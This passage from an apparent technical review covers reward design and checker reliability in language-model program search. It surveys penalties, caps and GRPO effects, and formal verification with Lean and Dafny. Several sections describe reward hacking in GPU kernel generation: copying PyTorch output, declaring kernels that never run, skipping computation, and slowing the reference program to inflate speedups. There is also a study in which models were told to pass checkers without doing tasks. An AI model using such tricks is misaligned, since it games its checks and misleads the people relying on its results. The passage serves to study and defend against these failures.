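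In one of the ten runs, the 46th program placed the points with differential evolution, a method that combines and mutates a population of trial solutions. It searched the whole unit square and added a penalty of 1,000 for every point outside the triangle. It scored 0.2641, and no later program in the run scored higher. Of the 466 programs that followed, 465 scored zero because they returned at least one point outside the triangle.

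The other run ended with a program that scored 0.9510. It passed the sides of the triangle as constraints to an optimiser that can use the distance to each side. It also started from 100 different arrangements and replaced the area of the smallest triangle with a smooth approximation that depends on all the small triangles.

Xing and colleagues blame the flat penalty, because it does not show which way to move a stray point. The triangle covers about 43% of the square, so 11 random points all fall inside it only about once in 10,000 tries. The penalty shrinks when fewer points are stray, but moving a stray point closer to the triangle does not reduce it until the point is inside. The explanation is plausible, but the two programs differ in three ways, and nobody reran the stalled program with only the penalty changed.

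The stalled program used the flat penalty in its own search, while the checker gave invalid arrangements zero in both runs. A strict checker can therefore work well with a graded score inside the evolved program. AlphaEvolve's search mode also lets the program use any internal score, because the checker scores only the finished object.

A search with a strict checker still depends on the model finding a first valid candidate. Even the successful run began with 42 rounds of invalid output. When Xing and colleagues repeated the task with Llama-3.1-8B, two open-source evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve, never produced a valid arrangement within 512 calls to the model. A simpler search that always revised the best program averaged 0.25. ShinkaEvolve, whose prompt included a warning against placing three points on a line, averaged 0.15. All these searches used frozen models, so the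 failures provided no training signal.

### Grading the kinds of failure

When most candidates fail, the reward can still differ between an empty answer and a program that almost works. *CALM* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used such a reward to train a small model to write heuristics, the rules that a solver follows, such as how to choose a bin for the next item. Each prompt contains one or more earlier heuristics, and the model proposes a new one.

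| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No description of the idea | −1.0 |
| No code | −0.95 |
| Badly formatted function | −0.9 |
| Crash or timeout | −0.85 |
| Heuristic uses randomness | −0.75 |
| Valid, but performs the same as a heuristic in the prompt | −0.6 |
| Valid, but worse than the best heuristic in the prompt | −0.375 to 0 |
| Better than the best heuristic in the prompt | 1 to 2 |

Every valid heuristic earns more than every invalid one, which is the first rule of feasibility-first ranking. The reward for an invalid heuristic depends only on the type of failure, so a high score does not increase it.

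Under GRPO, small differences in reward can have a large effect. Suppose four of the eight answers in a group crash and four contain no code. Their rewards differ by only 0.1, but after standardisation their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four answers had succeeded and four had failed. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards programs that crash. This is progress for a model that often writes no code, but if its groups contain nothing better than a crash for a long time, the model may become good at writing programs that crash.

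Training improved the model's heuristics. On a bin-packing problem, they used 0.71% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 1.78% without training. On the orienteering problem, where a route of limited length must collect as many prizes as possible, training reduced the shortfall from 19.9% to 17.4%. Each figure is an average of three runs.

Huang and colleagues also tried two other rewards for valid heuristics. One compared the heuristic's performance with that of the search's original starting algorithm instead of the heuristics in the prompt. On the orienteering problem, training with this reward gave a shortfall of 21.3%, worse than no training, probably because a prompt with a strong heuristic leads to strong answers whatever the model adds. Every version used the same set of grades for invalid answers, so the experiments cannot show whether five grades of failure work better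 than a single −1.

### A gate that favours familiar answers

A model can also pass a validity check more often by avoiding unusual candidates. Hovmand, Elsborg and colleagues (2026) observed this in one of their models for finding new crystals, in *Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR*. In their main system, a small network chooses a chemical formula, a separate frozen model predicts the crystal structure, and a simulation estimates whether the crystal is stable. The validity check covers the distances between atoms and whether the elements' usual charges can balance.

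An invalid crystal receives a fixed reward of −0.2. A valid one receives up to 1 for a weighted mix of stability, novelty and variety, plus a bonus that starts at 1 for a new formula and shrinks each time the formula recurs. GRPO compares 32 candidates at a time.

Hovmand and colleagues also trained with penalties of −0.1 and −0.5, with one run each, and kept −0.2 for the main system. GRPO's formula suggests that the size of the penalty should have little effect on how often candidate crystals are valid. Suppose 31 candidates in a group are valid, with rewards that average 1.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.15. The one invalid candidate gets an advantage of −4.9 if the penalty is −0.1 and −5.1 if it is −0.5. But if two valid candidates have rewards 0.15 apart, the difference between their advantages shrinks from 0.48 to 0.40. The larger penalty therefore discourages invalid candidates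 only slightly more, while training favors good candidates over mediocre ones less strongly.

For comparison, Hovmand and colleagues used the same reward to fine-tune two models that choose the formula and the structure together. The table gives results per 1,000 generated crystals for their main system and for Crystalite, one of those two models. "Discoveries" are crystals that are stable, novel and not repeats.

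| System | Valid | Distinct formulas | Valid crystals with a formula from the reference database | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystalite before fine-tuning | 470 | 988 | 166 | 15 |
| Crystalite after fine-tuning | 967 | 405 | 632 | 9 |
| Separate formula search, frozen structure model | 975 | 999 | 0 | 221 |

Fine-tuning doubled Crystalite's share of valid crystals, but it did so by making the model repeat formulas and return to known chemistry, and discoveries did not increase. The second model, KLDM, kept its variety, but its validity rose only from 45% to 53% and its discoveries stayed at about 14 per 1,000. The main system matched the fine-tuned Crystalite's validity rate and made far more discoveries with the same gate, so the gate alone does not explain the return to known chemistry. A validity rate of 97% is poor evidence of a successful search unless discoveries also increase.

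The choice of validity check also shaped what the system learned. Hovmand and colleagues trained another version of their main system with the check from a public benchmark, LeMat-GenBench, which accepts a different range of chemistry. Only 5.6% of the crystals from this version passed the study's own check, compared with 97.9% from the version trained with that check. Before using a hard gate, designers should compare two reasonable definitions of validity on the same candidates. If the definitions disagree often, the search will mostly learn to satisfy whichever one its designers chose.

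The same study has some of the clearest evidence that a graded signal among valid candidates helps. With a yes-or-no reward for novelty, 8.9% of the crystals were discoveries. Rewarding each structure by its distance from known ones raised this to 14.7%, and also comparing it with the search's earlier finds raised it to 22.1%. Hovmand and colleagues explain that once every formula in a group is new, a yes-or-no reward is the same for all candidates and cancels out in GRPO. They trained each version only once, so the spread between training runs is unknown.

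### When partial credit is safe

In some problems, designers can prove that a penalty is large enough to make the highest-scoring solution valid. One example is the graph problem where the score is the number of edges minus p for each triangle and four-cycle. If a graph contains t of these forbidden cycles, deleting one edge from each removes at most t edges and eliminates p · t in penalties. If p is greater than 1, the repaired graph always scores higher than the original, so the highest-scoring graph must be valid. The search can still use nearly valid graphs on the way to it.

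The proof depends on knowing how much a repair can lower the quality score. In the item-selection task, a repair may mean adding a required item that clashes with many others, or dropping a valuable item that lacks its requirement. The loss varies from problem to problem, so the fixed deduction of 0.15 could not cover all cases. A deduction of 1 would have been safe for quality scores between 0 and 1, but it would have reduced the quality term of every invalid set to zero, as the hard gate does.

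Feasibility-first ranking needs no such calculation, so it is attractive when valid candidates are rare and it is unclear how much repair the invalid ones need. But it undervalues near misses once the search has found anything valid. A search that keeps only its top few graphs would discard the 176-edge near miss in favour of valid graphs with 160 edges, even though the near miss is one deletion away from the record. The system could avoid this by storing a few of the best invalid candidates separately, while still excluding them from the final ranking.

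A hard gate on quality suits problems like that of Massoudi and colleagues, where at least a third of the candidates are valid from the start and breaking a rule can greatly raise the score. If valid candidates are so rare that most groups contain none, the gate must be combined with something else, such as graded failures, easier starting problems or a better prompt. Grading failures is also risky because each grade needs a test, and a model can learn to satisfy a weak test, such as a search for the word "graph".

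### What a cap changes

Partial credit concerns the bottom of the reward scale. A cap limits the top, where a false accept with an enormous score would sit. Suppose that a kernel earns a fixed reward for passing its tests, plus a speed term for any speedup s of at least 1:

min(0.375 · (log₂ s)², 1.5)

The term stops growing at a speedup of 4.

| Measured speedup | Speed term without the cap | Speed term with the cap |
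|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 2× | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4× | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8× | 3.375 | 1.5 |
| 100× | 16.6 | 1.5 |

The cap removes about 91% of the speed term for a false hundredfold speedup. It also removes 56% for a real eightfold speedup, which then earns the same reward as a fourfold one. Squaring the logarithm makes the reward for tiny speedups close to zero, so the model gains little by optimizing for timing noise.

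A cap weakens the push towards a false accept only if honest candidates score about as high as the capped false one, as the earlier calculation for a group of 64 showed. Suppose three honest kernels have speedups of 1, 2 and 4, and a false one has an apparent speedup of 100. Without the cap, GRPO gives the false kernel an advantage of 1.73 and the honest fourfold kernel −0.45, so training discourages the best honest result. With the cap, both get 0.98. If the honest speedups are only 1, 1 and 2, the cap lowers the false kernel's advantage only slightly, from 1.73 to 1.68.

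A smooth ceiling never gives two different speedups the same reward. Under the ceiling that Tehrani and colleagues used for GPT-5's kernels, an eightfold speedup still earns more than a fourfold one, but a false hundredfold speedup also earns more than any legitimate kernel.

Huang and colleagues give a heuristic a reward of at least 1 for any improvement on the heuristics in its prompt, and more for larger improvements, up to a maximum of 2. A heuristic that cuts the cost by 1% earns 1.01. One that halves the cost earns 2, and so does a false result that appears to cut it to a hundredth. The cap reduces the incentive to produce huge false improvements, but the minimum reward increases the incentive to produce tiny ones, since even a rounding error that barely beats the previous best would earn at least 1. Rejecting heuristics that use randomness removes one source of such false improvements.

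Huang and colleagues' second alternative reward gave exactly 1 for every improvement, whatever its size. The shortfall was almost the same on the orienteering problem, at 17.44% instead of 17.41%, but worse on bin packing, at 1.04% instead of 0.71%. This reward also dropped the extra deduction for copying and the grading of worse heuristics, so the cap may not have caused the worse bin packing result. Training with this reward still beat no training on both problems.

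There is also some evidence that a steeply growing bonus can make valid answers less common. Massoudi and colleagues added a bonus for beating a simple greedy solver, equal to 1 plus ten times the lead in scaled score. A lead of 0.3 therefore earned a bonus of 4 before weighting, while the quality term has a maximum of 1. The share of valid answers fell from 97.8% to 65.3%. They think that large swings in the bonus overwhelmed the validity signal and trained the model to take risks on high-scoring sets that broke the rules. They did not test a capped bonus, and their explanation is uncertain because the recipe is sensitive to other changes.

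Where to set a cap depends on how large a legitimate gain could be. TTT-Discover lowered the autocorrelation bound by about one part in 5,000, so a cap at twice the previous best would never affect a legitimate candidate, and any candidate that reached it would deserve a human check. In a kernel search that starts from unoptimised code, legitimate speedups of eightfold or more are quite possible, so a cap at fourfold would stop rewarding improvement before the search reached its best results. A system can also train on the capped reward but rank its stored programs by the uncapped score, provided that a person or a stricter checker examines the top programs before the search builds on them.

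## Trials of stronger checkers, independent re-checking and formal proof

In many of the kernel hacks described earlier, the output was right but PyTorch had computed it, so several teams added checks on what computed the output.

### Checking that the new kernel runs

In *DR. KERNEL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to write Triton kernels. The models first learned from examples generated by GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, they had three turns at each task and received test results and a timing breakdown after each turn. A correct kernel earned a reward of 1 plus its speedup over PyTorch, with the speedup term capped at 3.

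An earlier model, AutoTriton, was trained under a rule that gave zero reward to any program without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. A program could satisfy that rule by declaring a kernel and never calling it. Liu and colleagues' checker records which Triton kernels start while the program runs, and fails any program that starts none. It also runs each program in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes, because one submission had appeared fast by skipping the real computation in training mode.

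The share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch kept rising when training used this check, but training without it stopped improving after about 50 steps. Liu and colleagues scored both runs with the check, so stricter scoring of one run does not explain the difference. As the 14-billion-parameter model trained, hacks fell from about 20% to about 3% of its answers on KernelBench's Level 2. On Level 1, the trained model hacked in 1.7% of its answers, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton. These counts appear to come from the same check, and if so, they omit any hack it cannot detect.

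Checking whether a new kernel runs probably misses several of the six hacks that Tehrani and colleagues listed. It should catch a kernel in a branch that never runs, which their method of following names through the code does not. But it should pass a kernel that copies PyTorch's result, one that adds zero and one whose output the program throws away, because in all three a new kernel does run. The check adds little compute, since the checker has to run each program anyway.

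The training algorithm also affected how long the model kept improving. With GRPO, progress stopped after about 200 steps, but Liu and colleagues' own variant did better. Like TTT-Discover, it compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. In a full group of 16, this only multiplies every advantage by 16/15, but the factor grows when some answers drop out in later turns.

### Correct kernels that hardly matter

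A program can run a genuine new kernel and still leave nearly all the work to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimisation" and treat it separately from hacking. In one of their examples, the new kernel did a simple summation that took 0.014% of the program's GPU time. In a better program for another task, the new kernels took 86% of the GPU time.

Their remedy adds this share to the reward of a correct kernel:

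R = 1 + speedup + (time in new kernels / total GPU time)

A filter then drops most lazy answers from training. It discards an answer if the share is 30% or less, keeps it if the share is at least 40%, and keeps it with a rising probability in between. Together, the two changes substantially raised the proportion of kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch. A separate correction for differences between the generation and training software made training more stable but did not raise that proportion. A sharp cutoff at 30% worked less well than the gradual one but better than no profiling.

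Rewarding a kernel's share of the running time can favor slow kernels, because they take up more of that time than fast ones. Suppose a program spends 9 milliseconds on a convolution and 1 on an activation function, and the model replaces only the activation. If its kernel takes 0.5 milliseconds, the speedup is 1.05 and the share is 5%, which add up to about 1.11. If its kernel takes 6 milliseconds, the speedup is 0.67 and the share is 40%, which add up to 1.07. The slow kernel gets almost as much reward, and the filter keeps it while discarding the fast one. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term dominates, and in this example it does so narrowly. The rise in fast kernels suggests that their models did not end up relying on this loophole.

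The choice of baseline made a larger difference than any of these changes. On Level 2, 25.6% of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers were at least 1.2 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, but only 1.9% were that much faster than the output of PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. The share fell from 28.6% to 3.6% for GPT-5 and from 26.7% to 3.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. An engineer could therefore have got most of the "meaningful" speedups by turning on the compiler.

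### Rules and a model that reads the code

*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition of cheating. A rule-based check looks for calls to Triton kernels and flags reliance on PyTorch's ready-made operations. A language model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, then judges whether the program really implements the task in Triton. A program that fails either check gets no reward, even if its output is correct. The judge has about 30 times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter model being trained, so this check takes far more compute than recording which kernels run.

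Woo and colleagues scored the same kernels with and without these checks. The figures are the percentage of tasks with at least one correct attempt out of ten.

| Model | Level 1, without checks | Level 1, with checks | Level 2, without checks | Level 2, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| Taught by DeepSeek-R1, before reinforcement learning | 60 | 54 | 67 | 13 |
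| The same model after reinforcement learning | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| Taught by GPT-OSS 120B, before reinforcement learning | 73 | 64 | 25 | 13 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 78 | 76 | 30 | 23 |

Woo and colleagues cite the small difference on Level 1 as evidence that their models learned to write real kernels. The evidence is weaker on Level 2. The model taught by DeepSeek-R1 loses 54 points when the checks apply, the same as before reinforcement learning, and the model taught by GPT-OSS 120B loses 7, down from 12. The choice of teacher seems to have mattered more on these tasks than training with the checks.

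The pattern is similar for single attempts. For the model taught by DeepSeek-R1, the share of tasks where a single attempt passed the checks rose from 75% to 88% on Level 1, but only from 22% to 28% on Level 2. By default, Woo and colleagues trained only on Level 1 tasks. Training on Level 2 tasks did not help, perhaps because successes there were too rare. The comparison also tests the rules and the judge together, so it does not show whether the expensive judge was necessary.

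Besides forbidding cheating, the judge's instructions require all the core computation to be in Triton, and they require the kernel to address a known bottleneck and use the GPU's parallelism well. A program that keeps PyTorch's convolution and speeds up everything around it therefore fails. Liu and colleagues would accept that program as honest, and it may be the fastest available, since they found that their models could not match Nvidia's own library for convolutions.

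AutoTriton's results show how much a measured hacking rate depends on the rule for what counts as a hack. On Level 2, Liu and colleagues found that 30.6% of its answers were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, even after removing the hacks they could detect. Woo and colleagues found valid, correct answers to only 1% of the tasks, even with ten attempts at each. Most of AutoTriton's programs apparently ran a real kernel for only a small part of the task.

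Woo and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of training on up to five input shapes per task. This raised the share of Level 1 tasks solved from 76% to 88% for the model taught by GPT-OSS 120B, but left it at 78% for the other model.

### A rubric as part of the reward

A judge can also grade a program instead of only passing or failing it. In *StitchCUDA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model plans, a second writes CUDA code, and a third tests it and suggests improvements. They trained the second model, Qwen3-32B, with a rubric written by CUDA experts. Another copy of Qwen3-32B scored each program from 1 to 5 on four criteria: freedom from hacking, use of advanced techniques, how much of the program it optimised, and whether it followed instructions.

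A program earned nothing if its output was wrong or if the judge flagged serious hacking. Otherwise it earned

R = min((speedup + 0.3) · (1 + r), 5)

where r runs from −0.5, for the lowest score on every point, to 0.5 for the highest. Suppose a program that replaces one trivial operation runs 1.05 times as fast as PyTorch and scores 2 on every point. It earns 1.01. A more ambitious program that runs at 0.9 times PyTorch's speed and scores 4 on every point earns 1.5. The rubric thus pays for attempts that might lead to large speedups later. It also pays for the use of advanced techniques that bring no speedup, and a model could learn to add them for the judge's benefit.

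Li and colleagues then tested four versions of the coding model within the same system on 50 tasks, with up to 15 rounds per task. CUDA experts read the programs and counted a task as hacked if the program from any round only called PyTorch or contained hard-coded output. All four versions had explicit instructions not to do either. The last two columns cover the ten Level 3 tasks, which require complete neural networks, on an Nvidia H200.

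| Coding model | Tasks with hacking | Level 3 tasks solved | Average Level 3 speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin | 22 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B, not trained | 10 of 50 | 3 of 10 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained without the rubric | 16 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained with the rubric | 8 of 50 | 9 of 10 | 1.50 |

The paper's text gives 10 hacked tasks for the model trained without the rubric, but its counts for the three levels add up to 16. If 16 is right, training without the rubric increased hacking, and adding the rubric reversed the increase. Even then, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 16 and 8 about one time in ten. The effect on Level 3 speed is clearer, although it was measured on ten tasks.

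The rubric raised the estimated training time from 128 to 160 hours on an H200. It changes the model's reward, unlike the reviews in Weco AI's first study, in which agents criticised their own searches but kept the same scores. The trained model still hacked at least once on 8 of the 50 tasks, so Li and colleagues had people inspect every successful program before counting it. Manual inspection is practical for 50 tasks, but not for a long search.

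### Testing kernels inside a full framework

All of these checks run a kernel on its own or inside a small test program. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts each kernel into the software that would use it. Its 31 tasks come from code changes that developers had accepted into PyTorch and two systems for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. Each task is to speed up an existing kernel, change what it does, or write a new one.

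The researchers first run the project's own unit tests on each kernel. They then run a complete language model with the new kernel, measure the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark, and time how long a user waits for the first word and for each later one. A kernel succeeds if it does as well as the developers' version on the unit tests, does not reduce the model's accuracy, and reaches at least 98% of the speed of the developers' version on both timings.

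Five models attempted every task, for a total of 155 attempts. The kernel passed all the unit tests in 67 attempts (43%) but met all the conditions in only 29 (19%). More than half of the kernels that an ordinary checker would have accepted therefore failed in use.

One failure came from the kind of numerical error that worried the organisers of the TriMul competition. The generated kernel split a long sum into parts and added them in whatever order the GPU finished them, which slightly changes the result in floating-point arithmetic. It also rounded its results differently from the original. The errors were small enough to pass the unit tests, but they built up over dozens of layers and thousands of generated words until the model did worse on school mathematics problems. No tolerance set for the kernel alone could have shown whether the errors were acceptable, because that depends on the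 model that uses it.

Some of the accuracy failures may be noise. On average, 48% of the kernels that passed the unit tests left the model's accuracy intact. If the accuracy rule allows no margin, a harmless change that shifts the benchmark score at random would also fail about half the time.

Huang and colleagues argue that their design resists hacking. An outside program times the whole response, so work that a kernel moves to another queue still counts toward the measured time. The model uses each output immediately, so a stale or missing result soon damages its answers. The timer and the accuracy test run in separate processes that the kernel cannot alter. The argument is convincing for these three kinds of hack, but Huang and colleagues did not measure how often hacks succeed.

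The test is also slow, because every candidate needs a complete language model. Like Weco AI's hidden test of training speed, it can miss a real speedup in a kernel that takes up little of the running time. A search could use it only on the few top-ranked candidates, or as the strict second check that random audits need.

### Letting one model attack the checker and another repair it

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tried to find flaws in checkers before people noticed hacks, unlike the remedies described so far, which all began with known hacks. They started with 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent works at the command line. They instructed three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to pass each task's checker without doing the task. The models could not see the checker's code.

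They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Of 4,848 passing attempts, a language-model judge classified 3,632 as hacks and the rest as real solutions. Zhong and colleagues read the attempts for the first 49 affected tasks and found no real solutions misclassified as hacks. The 16% measures how many checkers a model can cheat when told to, not how often models cheat unprompted. It probably underestimates the number of checkers that can be cheated, since other models might find other flaws.

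Many tasks had more than one flaw. On one, the agent was supposed to set up a virtual display, and the models found three unrelated ways to fake it. Repairing a single flaw would have left the other two open, so Zhong and colleagues repeat the process in a loop:

1. A "hacker" model has up to three attempts to pass the checker without solving the task. It may read the checker's code.
2. A "fixer" model changes the checker so that it rejects the successful hack.
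3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly. If the new checker rejects the honest solution, the change is undone and the fixer tries again.

The loop ends after the hacker fails three times or after ten rounds. Fixers whose tasks use the same test code can share repairs through a common store.

Access to the checker's code helped the hacker models. On KernelBench, a submission can raise its measured speedup by making the reference program slower. Hacker models with access did this twice on one task, once with a reported speedup of 93,862. No model did it in 49 attempts without access.

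Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then tested the repaired checkers against stronger models. Some attackers received descriptions of hacks that other teams had published, and others had to find their own.

| Benchmark and attacker | Successful attacks before repair | Successful attacks after repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro with published hacks | 62% | 0% |
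| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro with published hacks | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% | 17% |

The KernelBench results come from attacks on one task, matrix multiplication. The repairs should carry over to other Level 1 tasks, since all 100 share the same test code. Indeed, fixers working on other tasks wrote every line of the final matrix multiplication checker. The Terminal Bench figures cover 77 tasks. Each task there has its own tests, which probably explains why the loop helped much less.

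A checker may still have flaws even if every attack in a trial fails. If 100 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. A false accept too rare to show up in such a trial can still become the top result of a long search.

The repairs also caused a false reject. On KernelBench, the fixer blocked PyTorch's standard tool for compiling CUDA code inside a Python program along with the real hacks, and no one noticed at the time. Zhong and colleagues report that the share of honest attempts that passed did not fall, but to save time they had used the benchmark's reference solution, which does not use the tool, instead of a solver model. The kernels that Li and colleagues print as examples, from both StitchCUDA and Kevin, rely on the tool, and a search that used this checker would have lost all such kernels. A solver that writes varied honest solutions is more likely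 to expose this kind of mistake, and Zhong and colleagues used one for Terminal Bench.

### What a formal proof certifies

A formal proof can show that a claim holds for every input, which no amount of attacking and repairing a test suite can do. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Someone first writes the claim in Lean's language. If Lean then accepts a proof, the claim follows from the axioms, and the check doesn't rely on test points or tolerances.

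Lean certifies the claim as written, however, and the written claim may differ from the intended one. Take the autocorrelation inequality again. A natural way to state a new bound is that some nonnegative step function f on the interval satisfies

max(f∗f) / (∫f)² < 1.5029

Lean's mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so the function that is zero everywhere has a ratio of zero, which proves the claim. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but it would establish nothing about C₁. The claim needs the added condition that the integral of f is positive.

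A missing condition can be harder to notice. If the statement omitted the requirement that f be nonnegative, a proof could establish the value of 1.4557 that AlphaEvolve reached for the other version of the problem, and that number looks plausible. One useful test is to try to prove a bound known to be false. C₁ is at least 1.28, so if Lean accepts a proof that it is at most 1, something is wrong with the statement.

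A formal statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so it is far easier for a person to review. In a construction search, people can also write the statement once and let the system supply only the candidate, which prevents the system from weakening the claim. The main obstacle is computing time. The overlap sums of the record step function involve about 450 million different products. An ordinary program computes them quickly, but a proof assistant takes much longer because it has to justify each calculation. It makes sense to reserve formal proof for the final record and use a fast checker during the search. Formal proof adds little where an exact check is simple, as with circle packings written in fractions.

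### Rewards from a program verifier

The programming language Dafny applies the same idea to software. The programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs, and an automatic verifier tries to prove that the code meets this specification for every permitted input. A kernel that fails at an untested width could not pass such a check.

The specification can still be too weak. If it only requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A model that writes both the program and the specification can raise its reward by weakening the specification. The verifier does not measure speed, so a search for faster programs still needs a trustworthy timer. A proof about exact real numbers does not by itself cover a program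 that rounds to 16 bits.

A sound verifier also does not guarantee that training will generalise. In one study that trained a language model on Dafny tasks, the training reward reached 0.752 while the reward on validation tasks fell from 0.581 to 0.539. If the verifier applied the same rules to both sets, false accepts are unlikely to explain the gap. The model may have learned habits that worked only on its training tasks. The researchers also warned that a pass from the verifier is evidence only that a program meets its written specification. Someone still has to judge whether that specification describes a useful program.

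### From a construction to a formal proof

Georgiev and colleagues combined construction search with formal proof in their work on Kakeya sets over finite fields. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction, and Deep Think, a Google model for long mathematical reasoning, wrote an ordinary proof that it works in general. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal proofs, then turned that argument into a formal proof that was checked in Lean.

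AlphaEvolve's checker can test a construction only for particular field sizes, and the search for tilings went wrong because of the same limitation. The written proof covers all sizes but may contain a mistake. Checking the proof in Lean rules out mistakes in the reasoning.

The chain was not completed for the closely related Nikodym problem. For every point in the space, a Nikodym set must contain a line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. AlphaEvolve and Deep Think suggested ideas for a construction, but Terence Tao, who worked on the project, developed the final construction and wrote its proof himself. A good candidate does not always have a pattern that a model can explain, and formalisation requires such an explanation.

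Formal proof has since been used on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported. Many of them come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

To review a manuscript with a Lean proof, a mathematician can compare the formal statement with the theorem in the text, check the definitions, and use Lean to list any assumptions the proof relies on. If a manuscript has no Lean proof, someone has to follow the whole argument. If that took an expert one week per manuscript, 100 manuscripts would take about two years of work. Mathematicians outside OpenAI have had almost no time for either kind of review.
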